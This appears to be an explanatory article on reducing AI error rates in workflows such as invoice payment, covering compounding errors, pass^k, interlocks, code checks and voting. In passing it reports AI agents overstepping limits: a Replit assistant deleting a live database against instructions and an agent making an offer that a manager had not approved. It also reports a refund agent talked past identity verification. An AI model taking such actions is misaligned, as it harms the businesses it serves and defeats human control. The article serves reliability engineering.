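# Closing the last few percent of AI errors with human review, interlocks and ordinary code

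## The last few percent of errors and what is added to remove them

A company that buys from many suppliers receives invoices, mostly as scans and PDFs, and has to turn each one into a payment. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do most of this work. The model reads the supplier's name, the bank account and the amounts, matches the invoice to an order and drafts the payment. Suppose it handles 97 in 100 invoices correctly from start to finish under real working conditions, which means its task reliability is 97%.

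If the company let this system pay bills unattended, three in every hundred payments would be wrong. Some errors would be harmless, such as a cost booked to the wrong department, but others would send money to a stranger's account. The wrong payments look like the correct ones, so someone would have to check all hundred to find them, which is the work the company wanted to stop doing.

The mistakes can be very ordinary. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), a comparison of models on invoices, found that on one set of clean documents the models did much worse on the IBAN (the international bank account number) than on any other field. A common mistake was reading a zero as the letter O. According to *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), which discusses financial documents generally, a wrong value that passes automatically is a financial or compliance error, while sending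 a correct value to a person takes only a little extra time. The company therefore needs to know how many invoices can go through without review at an error rate it can accept, which average accuracy does not quite measure.

The same problem comes up with prescriptions and with software that goes live without review. The usual response is to leave the model unchanged and work on its scaffolding, the code around the model that orders the steps, supplies inputs, constrains outputs and decides what happens next. Many engineers call this code a "harness". The aim is to reduce the residual error, the share of cases still wrong after every check and review.

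### How small errors add up

The 97% above is for whole invoices. Published accuracy figures are often for single fields or steps, which are much easier to get right. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

Processing an invoice might take ten steps: reading the supplier, invoice number, date, bank account, net amount, tax and total, then matching the order, choosing the ledger account and setting the payment date. If each step is right 97% of the time, all ten are right about 74% of the time (0.97^10), so roughly one invoice in four contains a mistake. To get the whole invoice right 97% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

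| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

*Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) found that one commercial tool extracted 94% of fields correctly. If each invoice had ten such fields with independent errors, only 54% of invoices would be free of mistakes.

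Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, p^n can be too low or too high. A smudged scan, for example, spoils several fields at once. The errors are then concentrated on a few invoices, more of the others are error-free, and p^n is too low. On long tasks, p^n can instead be too high. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) ran ten models as agents, which work through a task by choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. The average over all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the formula's prediction of about 34%.

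The paper attributes the shortfall to an agent's tendency to stick with a wrong move. That can't fully explain it, because once an uncorrected error has made a run fail, further errors don't lower the success rate. For success to drop below p^n, the later stretches must be harder even for runs that have gone well so far, perhaps because the agent has more to keep track of. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) does find that accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, but those averages include runs that had already gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and adds that long runs tend to end either fine or badly derailed. That seems about right. The formula shows roughly how reliable each step of a long task must be, but the success rate of the whole task has to be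 measured directly.

The formula also leaves out repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of repair in a simple model with made-up but reasonable numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run carrying an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps, and half of those carry an error. If each step also has a 25% chance of catching and fixing an existing error, about six runs in ten survive, nearly all of them clean, even though clean runs still pick up errors at the same 3% rate.

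Some evidence suggests that agents leave errors uncorrected even when they have the information to catch them. Wang and colleagues had an AI annotator read 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover, but it suggests that many failures could have been caught with information already available.

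### The four additions

Some errors can be removed by replacing a model's step with deterministic code, which is ordinary software that gives the same output for the same input. Language models do not reliably do this. Will Larson describes a typical case in *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*. An agent was supposed to tell colleagues only about critical security alerts, but it kept passing on some less serious ones, however firmly Larson worded the instructions. Larson then added a short script that read the severity field and dropped any alert not marked critical, leaving the model the fuzzier task of working out which team owned the problem. Larson reports that the new version "works 100% of the time". Such code applies a rule the same way every time, but the rule may still be wrong or fail to fit a case nobody foresaw.

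**Code that checks an output.** The model still does the step, but code checks the result before anything uses it. For example, code can check that an invoice's net amount, tax and any rounding add up to the gross amount. Such a check can guarantee that it stops every output that breaks its rule, but it cannot catch errors the rule does not cover, such as a misread invoice number.

An **interlock** makes a dangerous action impossible unless set conditions hold, whatever the model outputs. The term comes from machinery, such as microwave ovens that will not run with the door open. In software, a payment service might refuse to pay any account that is not on a list of approved suppliers. An interlock can rule out the action it covers, provided no other route leads to the same action, but it cannot make the work correct. The payment service could still send the wrong amount to an approved supplier.

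An instruction to the model is not an interlock. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant could still do this because the instructions did not restrict its access to the database.

**A human reviewer**, or "human in the loop", must approve or correct a case before it takes effect. Reviewers can use judgment where nobody has written a rule, and they can telephone the supplier. They have the chance to stop an error but may still miss it. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects with no visible symptoms, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

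### What "full reliability" means

Even all four of these additions together do not bring the error rate to zero. When engineers call a system fully reliable, they can defensibly mean only that its residual error is below a tolerance stated in advance. For aviation, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The acceptable error rate depends on the harm an error would do, so one workflow may need several limits. A company might accept one invoice in 200 being recorded in the wrong ledger account but want far fewer than one in 100,000 paid to a stranger. The acceptable rate also depends on whether a person oversees the system. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

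Certainty is possible only relative to a formal specification, which describes the software's required behavior precisely enough for mathematical proof. Programmers can sometimes prove that a piece of code meets its specification for every possible input. Given some assumptions about the database and the bank, for example, they could prove that no invoice number ever triggers two payments. They could not prove that the company pays what it owes, because that depends on whether the goods arrived and what the two sides agreed. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that an item in an agent's stored information can pass every test of being intact and still be wrong, since its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means.

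In the invoice workflow, engineers can prove that the code that moves the money is correct, but they can only estimate how often the model misreads the page.

### Better models or better surroundings

All this takes work, and there is a reasonable case for not doing much of it, because models keep improving. A company that spends half a year building scaffolding around a model that is 97% accurate may find that the next model doesn't need it.

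In June 2025, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, predicted on Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that much of what developers were building would be "washed away by scale". Brown's example was the elaborate systems engineers had built to get something like reasoning out of a model by calling it many times. Models trained to reason later did better when given just the question. Brown still thought scaffolding was worth having if it helps a product now, but advised against spending six months on something that may be obsolete in six months.

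Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, is the best-known proponent of the slower view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Karpathy described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes the same amount of work again. Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in Karpathy's five years there. Karpathy thinks production software is similar, because a single mistake can expose the personal records of millions of people. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that self-driving teams had to build basic perception from nothing, whereas language models start with a good deal of general understanding. Karpathy was not sure how much of that understanding really comes without extra work.

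The two views are closer than they sound. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort, then that effort cuts errors tenfold each time, which is a very good return. Someone who expects AI companies to keep supplying that effort can accept the march of nines and still decide to wait. The remaining disagreement is about whether the effort will reduce the errors that matter to a particular customer, and whether anyone will have shown that it did.

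The best evidence against simply waiting for better models comes from Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research and simulated customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy climbed over those 24 months, but their reliability score, which combines consistency between runs, robustness to small changes and the ability to predict failure, rose only a little. They designed the score to be independent of accuracy, which weakens this evidence, because a company that cares about the share of wrong payments gains from higher accuracy regardless of the score. The newest models also broke the rules of the customer-service task much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

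Rabanser and colleagues argue that a model's capability guarantees its reliability only if the model is never wrong. Otherwise, two models with equal accuracy can differ in how easily a company can guard against their errors. If a model always fails on the same recognizable kind of invoice, the company can send those invoices to a person, but if it fails on a different handful at each attempt, the company can't tell which ones to send.

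A better model also cannot repair faults outside it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioners' accounts and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. Even if a model really had reached one error in 10,000, its owner would still need evidence that it achieved that rate on their own invoices.

Both sides are probably right about different kinds of scaffolding. Code that compensates for a model's weak reasoning will soon become obsolete, but a limit on which accounts can receive money will stay useful even as models improve. Brown conceded something similar in the same interview, saying that a robot can't undo breaking an object, so it makes sense to simulate the move first.

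The finance software company Ramp both waits for better models and limits what its agents can do. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with the company, its chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, said Ramp had learned to "wait it out" after repeatedly removing scaffolding that models had outgrown. (Anthropic sells Ramp the model they discuss, so the Q&A is likely to be enthusiastic.) His colleague Austin Ray said Ramp adds "good old fashioned hard controls", giving agents only the access the job needs. Sengottuvelu said that when Ramp looks for new work to hand over, it favors cases where it knows in advance the worst thing a bug could do.

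## Setting a target and measuring the model alone

A company can calculate its limit for each kind of mistake from that mistake's average cost, c. If the company is willing to lose b per case to mistakes of that kind, it can tolerate a rate of b/c. The cost c includes correcting the mistake and any loss that remains afterwards.

An invoice recorded in the wrong ledger account might take $20 of an accountant's time to find and fix. If the company accepts an average cost of 10 cents per invoice for this kind of error, it can tolerate one in 200 invoices. If the average invoice is for $20,000 and the bank recovers half of any money sent to strangers, each payment to the wrong recipient costs about $10,000, so the same 10 cents allows only one in 100,000. Even that limit may be too lenient, because it is based on the average loss. A company that could not survive losing a single $2 million payment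 needs a stricter limit for payments of that size.

Much of the gap between the two limits comes from how easily an error can be reversed. A ledger entry stays inside the company, where someone can correct it at the end of the month, but a payment leaves the company and is harder to recover. Messages can be just as hard to take back. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a day's work in a simulated office. One agent, acting as a television programming director, offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. It then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

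The frequency and severity of errors should be measured separately, because a combined score can hide the difference between frequent minor errors and rare severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of a violation, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in one task out of 100 therefore scores 0.9975, as does an agent that commits a severe one in one task out of 400. With the invoice figures above, the second agent could be far worse, because a lost payment costs 500 times as much as a ledger error, while the score weights a severe violation only four times as heavily as a minor one. Rabanser and colleagues also report the two parts separately, and they leave safety out of their overall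 reliability score so that a good average doesn't hide rare, severe failures.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed testing scheme, also keeps its measures separate and requires testers to set the minimum acceptable results before running any tests. This is sensible because people who have seen the results will be tempted to choose minimums that the system meets.

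### Running the same task more than once

Many tests run each task once and report the average, but a model may succeed on a task today and fail on it tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words where they could, and the results still varied between runs. They attribute the variation to causes such as tiny rounding differences and load on the provider's servers.

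A common measure of repeatability is pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. For a task with success probability p, pass^k is p^k, and for a set of tasks it is the average of those values. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is much easier to achieve.)

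Suppose two agents each handle 95% of invoices correctly. The first has a 5% chance of failing each time it tries any invoice, so its pass^8 is 0.95^8, or about 66%. The second always succeeds on the same 95% of invoices and always fails on the other 5%, so its pass^8 is 95%.

Pass^8 shows which remedy could work, but it isn't the error rate the company will see, because both agents make about the same number of errors if each processes a month's invoices once. Voting, which means running the model several times and taking the most common answer, would cut the first agent's errors from 5% to about 0.7% with three runs, if its failures are independent. Voting wouldn't help the second agent, which would give the same wrong answer all three times. The company has to give the invoices that agent gets wrong to ordinary code or a person, and it can start by looking for what those invoices have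 in common.

Nobody knows a task's true success probability, so testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 18 successes in 20 runs, this gives a pass^8 of 35%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut comes out too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

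They also stress that testers must calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising the overall 95% to the eighth power would give both invoice agents 66% and hide the difference between them. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, adds that the figure predicts the results of new attempts only if the runs are independent and the setup stays the same.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times.

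| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus 5 is much closer to the agent that fails the same tasks every time. A company could hand over nearly twice as many of these tasks to Opus 5 as to GPT-5.4 with some confidence, while repeated attempts would help GPT-5.4 more.

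The pattern holds for a more recent model. In the simulated office of Barres and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. If its failures were equally likely on every task, it would complete about 32% of them three times out of three, and if they were entirely fixed, 68%. The actual figure was 50%, about halfway between. (The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so these rates are probably lower than on ordinary office work.)

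A company may care more about whether the model can handle every invoice from a particular supplier than whether it can handle the same invoice repeatedly. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measures something close to this, using ten different instances of each recurring type of task. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of instances and handled all ten for 40.6% of the types. If failures had been spread evenly across the types, it would have handled all ten for only about 9%. The failures were concentrated in certain types of work, which helps a company that can keep those types away from the agent.

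### Whether newer models are more reliable

The finding by Rabanser and colleagues that reliability rose much less than accuracy rests on twelve metrics, which they group into four dimensions:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- **Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
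- **Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on the other benchmark, GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files.

Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. For example, if an airline's agent should approve a refund and does so in three runs out of five, p̂ is 0.6 and the task scores 0.04. The task would score 1 if all five runs succeeded or all five failed. Over many runs, the invoice agent with random failures would score 0.81 and the one with fixed failures would score 1.

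This formula can penalize progress. If a new model succeeds three times out of five on a task that its predecessor always failed, the score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04. New abilities may well appear first as occasional successes, so some of the lag in consistency could be a side effect of rising accuracy. But rising accuracy doesn't easily explain why some models still did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

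Later results on newer models are more encouraging. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which involved several of the same researchers, applied part of the same framework to five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The models had to rerun the code behind published research and reproduce its results. The most accurate model was also the most consistent. The models succeeded in 93% of runs on average, and a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to be inconsistent. The result is therefore partly arithmetic, but a company also wants a model that is both accurate and consistent.

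On harder tasks the gap remains large. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building and changing video games, found that the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when agents had to succeed in all five runs rather than at least one. The models ranked in nearly the same order by single-run success as by success in all five runs. Li and colleagues found a clearer exception in GPT-6 Astra, which came fifth on average success but second on succeeding all 20 times. Choosing the more accurate model is therefore a reasonable first guess, but the company still needs repeated runs to find out what kind of failures the model makes.

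### Why 99% is hard to measure

The best-known measurements of how well AI agents perform on longer tasks come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organization that tests what agents can do. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones.

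METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks or a different statistical method could then change the result considerably. Even the 50% figures are sensitive to such choices. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

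A 50% success rate can also be an average of tasks the agent reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task only six times, so some of the tasks with consistent results could turn out mixed with more attempts.

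One way around the shortage of data is to calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need to do it. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), and the horizon for any other success rate p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

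For an agent that completes two-hour tasks 50% of the time, this gives a horizon of about 39 minutes at 80% reliability, 18 minutes at 90%, under two minutes at 99% and ten seconds at 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter. If horizons double every seven months, as METR had found at the time, each additional nine takes about two more years for tasks of a given length.

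Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) concluded that the constant rate was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It gives the chance of success as exp(−(λt)^k). When k is 1, this is the constant-rate model, and when k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI agents. Compared with a constant-rate model with the same 50% horizon, this predicts more success on tasks longer than that horizon and less on shorter ones. The two-hour agent's 99% horizon drops from under two minutes to about six seconds.

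METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on theoretical grounds but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Because the two curves fit almost equally well but disagree so much, neither is a basis for letting an agent make payments.

The risk could also fall without agents getting steadier as they work. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the risky ones tend to fail early, and the surviving runs are mostly on safer tasks. Ord had already noted this possibility in 2025, and METR's thirds suggest such a mixture. If so, a single curve through all the results would be a poor guide to any particular type of work, even if it fitted well. The company therefore has to count errors on its own invoices.

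### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the company tests n invoices and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The test rules out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

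To show an error rate below 0.1%, the company therefore needs about 3,000 invoices without a single error. Testing its limit of one ledger error in 200 takes about 600 invoices without a ledger error. Testing its limit of one stray payment in 100,000 takes about 300,000 without a stray payment, or more than twelve years of work at 2,000 invoices a month. That is too long for a practical test of the model alone, so the company needs another safeguard against stray payments, such as an interlock.

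Small tests with perfect scores prove very little. One agent in the study by Nadgir and colleagues completed all 39 tasks, and the 95% interval for its true success rate still reached down to 91%. An agent that handles ten instances out of ten of some type of task could have an error rate as high as 26%. (The 3/n approximation gives 30% here, because it is less accurate for small n.)

A good model can also easily fail the test. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would get through 3,000 invoices without an error only about 22% of the time. The company can allow for one error by planning a larger test of about 4,700 invoices, but it has to decide this in advance. If it fixes each error it finds and reruns the same invoices until they all pass, the clean result shows only that the system can handle those invoices.

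Repeated runs don't count as extra cases. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as separate tasks gave a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.025, when the correct figure was 0.073. Running 300 invoices ten times helps separate random failures from consistent ones, but it can't replace testing 3,000 different invoices.

The test invoices also have to resemble the ones the system will handle, including bad scans and invoices from new suppliers. The result applies only to the version tested, so the company has to start the count again if it switches to a new model or substantially changes the instructions.

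### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes the tester knows the right answer. An answer key with mistakes in 1% of cases would barely change the measured error rate of a model that is wrong 20% of the time. But if the model is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, its measured error rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Nearly all the apparent errors would be mistakes in the key, and the company might spend months trying to fix a model that was already good enough.

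Such mistakes are common even in well-known benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Agents scored higher on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set, and their stated confidence matched their results much better. They had looked overconfident on the full set because the faulty answer key marked correct answers wrong.

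Consistency did not reliably improve on the clean tasks. This may be because the formula gives five successes and five failures the same score of 1, so a wrong answer key can turn one into the other without changing the score. A mistake in the key then looks just like a consistent failure of the model. The company should have someone look at the original documents before it writes code or assigns staff to handle the invoices that always fail.

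Some of these faults are noticed only once models become good. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, including wrong answers and impossible tasks, and another 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous because they make a bad system look safe. If the clerk who prepared the answer key also read a zero in an account number as the letter O, the model's mistake matches the key and counts as a success. Careless grading has the same effect. Li and colleagues found that 85% of failed runs had ended normally, with a final message and no open question, so a grader who trusted that message would have passed them. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade runs without the task-specific criteria, four missed more than half of the failures.

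Rechecking every case where the model and the key disagree will find the first kind of mistake but not the second. Finding the second kind also requires someone to check a random sample of the cases where they agree against the original invoices.

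## Giving steps to ordinary code and splitting up the rest

Once the company knows which mistakes the model makes, it can check which steps need a model. The first version of a workflow often gives the model all the documents, rules and tools, and lets it choose what to do next. Reading a crumpled scan needs a model, but ordinary code can add 30 days to a date.

In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, on the engineering blog of the software company Salesforce, Sharma and Hegde say that if an engineer can write some logic as an algorithm and test it, it probably doesn't belong in the model. Their colleague Mui, in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, asks how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. Deciding whether a customer has proved their identity leaves no room for it, but the wording of a friendly request for an order number can vary a lot.

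In practice, the division might go like this:

1. Let the model do the whole task as an agent for a while, and keep the logs. Larson starts this way in *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* because it shows which parts are hard.
2. List the steps, and move to code every one whose rule someone can write down and test. Arithmetic, lookups, sorting and scheduling nearly always qualify.
3. Leave reading, classifying and drafting with the model. Give each call only the material it needs and a fixed form for the answer.
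4. Have code run the steps in order and carry the results between them, so that the model can't skip one.
5. Put every "always" and "never" into code. If invoices above $50,000 always go to the finance director, code should compare the amount with the limit and send them there.

Larson finds that a coding agent given the logs, the old prompt and brief instructions usually produces a working replacement in a few minutes.

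Mui gives a good example of why the fourth and fifth items matter. While testing an early refund agent, a Salesforce engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. Salesforce then moved the decision out of the model. In the new version, the refund step cannot start until a verification function returns success, so a customer cannot get past the check by persuading the model.

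### The invoice workflow before and after

In the company's first version, an agent receives the PDF, two pages of instructions, access to the supplier and order records, and a tool for drafting payments. The instructions explain how to work out the payment date and tell the agent to report any change in a supplier's bank account, which it usually does. In the second version, code runs the workflow and calls the model only for particular steps.

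| Step | Second version |
|---|---|
| Supplier, invoice number, date, net amount, tax, total | The model reads them from the page into a fixed form |
| Bank account | Code takes it from the supplier's record |
| Matching the order | Code finds the supplier's open order for the same amount, and asks the model only if there are none or several |
| Ledger account | The model chooses from a list |
| Payment date | Code adds the supplier's payment terms to the invoice date |
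| Changed bank details | Code compares the account on the page with the record and sends any difference to a person |

On most invoices, code now handles three of the original ten steps. If the other seven are still right 97% of the time each, the whole invoice is right about 81% of the time (0.97^7), up from 74% but still far from enough. Code also can't correct a bad input. If the model misreads the invoice date, code will calculate the wrong payment date, and if the model picks the wrong supplier, code will look up the wrong bank account.

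Sharma and Hegde describe a harder case at Salesforce, which found that 86% of its containers (packaged pieces of running software) were using less than 20% of the processor capacity they had requested. Salesforce wanted an agent to lower the requests. The settings were spread across several configuration systems that could override one another, and even experienced engineers struggled to tell which setting applied. The team kept adding instructions until the prompt resembled "software written in English". It then split the work among several agents and added reviewer agents, but the agents could still produce a different plan for the same repository on each run.

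In the version that worked, a model explores the repository and describes the settings it finds. An integer linear programming solver then picks the new values. The solver is ordinary software that finds the best combination of whole-number values under given constraints, and its choices, unlike the agents' plans, don't vary from run to run. A second model call writes the changes.

Sharma and Hegde say that reliability improved dramatically, but they give no error rates before or after. Salesforce also sells the agent-building software that Mui describes. Larson's account is more independent because Larson doesn't sell a model or an agent platform, but "100% of the time" is still one engineer's impression of one workflow. Together, these reports are good evidence that the pattern is practical, but weak evidence for how many errors it removes.

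### Forcing the answer into a format

Code can use a model's answer only if it arrives in the expected form. Constrained decoding guarantees that form as the model writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. Under constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer, sets the probability of all others to zero and picks from the rest. If a date must have the form year-month-day, after "2026-" only tokens that could begin a month remain.

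The method works well for its intended purpose. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which one such tool removed 96% of syntax errors. Another, which enforced a programming language's rules about data types, more than halved the errors that stop a program from compiling.

Constraining a model's output can occasionally correct a value too. German bank account numbers contain only digits after the first two letters, so a constrained model could not write the letter O for a zero there. But it could still read a 3 as an 8, or turn March 12 into December 3, since both are valid dates. Trooskens and colleagues note that checking an answer against a required structure catches structural errors but not invented content.

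A strict form can even create errors. If the form requires an amount and a coffee stain covers it on the invoice, the model still has to enter something. The form should therefore allow "unreadable" as an answer, and code should send those invoices to a person.

### Having the model write the program

Writing the code used to be the expensive part of dividing work this way, and models have made it much cheaper. Trooskens and colleagues, several of whom work at the automation company XY.AI, study a system in which a model writes a program once, and from then on only the program runs. They call this compiled AI, after the compilers that translate source code before it runs.

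The user first writes a specification of the workflow. Software picks tested templates for routine parts such as database access, and the model fills in the business logic, usually a function of 20 to 50 lines. The result must then pass four stages in order: a check for security flaws, a check of syntax and data types, an isolated run on sample inputs, and a comparison of its outputs with known correct answers. If the program fails a stage, the model gets the error message and tries again.

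They tested this on 400 function-calling tasks, in which a system must turn a plain-language request into the right software command. The system completed 384. The other 16 programs ran without trouble but gave wrong answers, and the fourth stage stopped them before deployment. Writing a program used about 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly used 552 per request, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests.

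Trooskens and colleagues report 100% reliability for the programs that passed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a deterministic program that has passed a test will pass the same test again. The figure is little evidence of how the programs handle inputs that the test answers didn't cover. If those answers didn't include a supplier whose terms run from the end of the month, the program may get that supplier's payment date wrong every time. But a person can read the program, find the faulty line and fix it permanently, which isn't possible with a model's intermittent errors.

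Their medical example shows both the attraction and the risk. An insurer has to decide whether to cover a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. The model extracts four facts from the patient's chart: whether they have type 2 diabetes, their A1C (a measure of blood sugar), their body mass index (BMI) and whether other treatments have failed. Code then approves the drug if the patient has diabetes, or if their BMI is at least 30 and other treatments have failed. Anyone can see why the code approved or refused a request.

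The specification also requires the BMI to be between 10 and 100. But the published code sends a case to a person only if the A1C looks implausible, and the A1C isn't used in the decision. The extraction function, which the example doesn't show, may check the BMI. Even so, someone should compare the generated code with the specification line by line, because a missing rule is easy to overlook in tidy code.

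The same study's invoice test comes closest to a controlled comparison. It used 5,680 documents, many of them poor scans. A program that searched for fixed text patterns, without a model, read 20.3% of key fields correctly, but only 10.1% of customer names and 9.2% of amounts. A version in which code ran the workflow and called a model for each reading step got 80.0% right, the same as giving the model the whole job. This split version was more accurate on individual invoice lines (80.4% against 74.5%) and took less than half as long on a typical invoice.

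So the division of labor made the workflow faster and easier to inspect, but the model didn't read the key fields any better. This fits the arithmetic above, because code removes errors only from the steps it takes over.

*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a similar design, which a separate group developed to keep private data away from the model. The model writes the analysis program from a description of the data and never has access to the data. That two groups arrived at this design independently suggests it is a natural one, but doesn't provide a second measurement of its reliability.

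### A million steps without an error

For steps that have to stay with a model, a company can split the work into very small pieces and have the model do each one several times. The most extreme demonstration is MAKER, which *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Earlier research had found that leading models usually managed five or six disks when asked for the whole solution, and almost never many more.

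MAKER has three parts. First, each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The prompt leaves out the thousands of earlier moves, so there is less in it to confuse the model.

Second, the system votes on every move. It keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and suppose, as the worst case, that all wrong answers are identical. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped one is ((1−p)/p)^k times as likely. This is true of every such pair, so the right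 answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

All s steps have to succeed, which gives

p_full = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If a model is right 99% of the time, (1−p)/p is about 0.0101, so requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead k | Error rate per step | Chance of a million steps without an error | Average answers per step |
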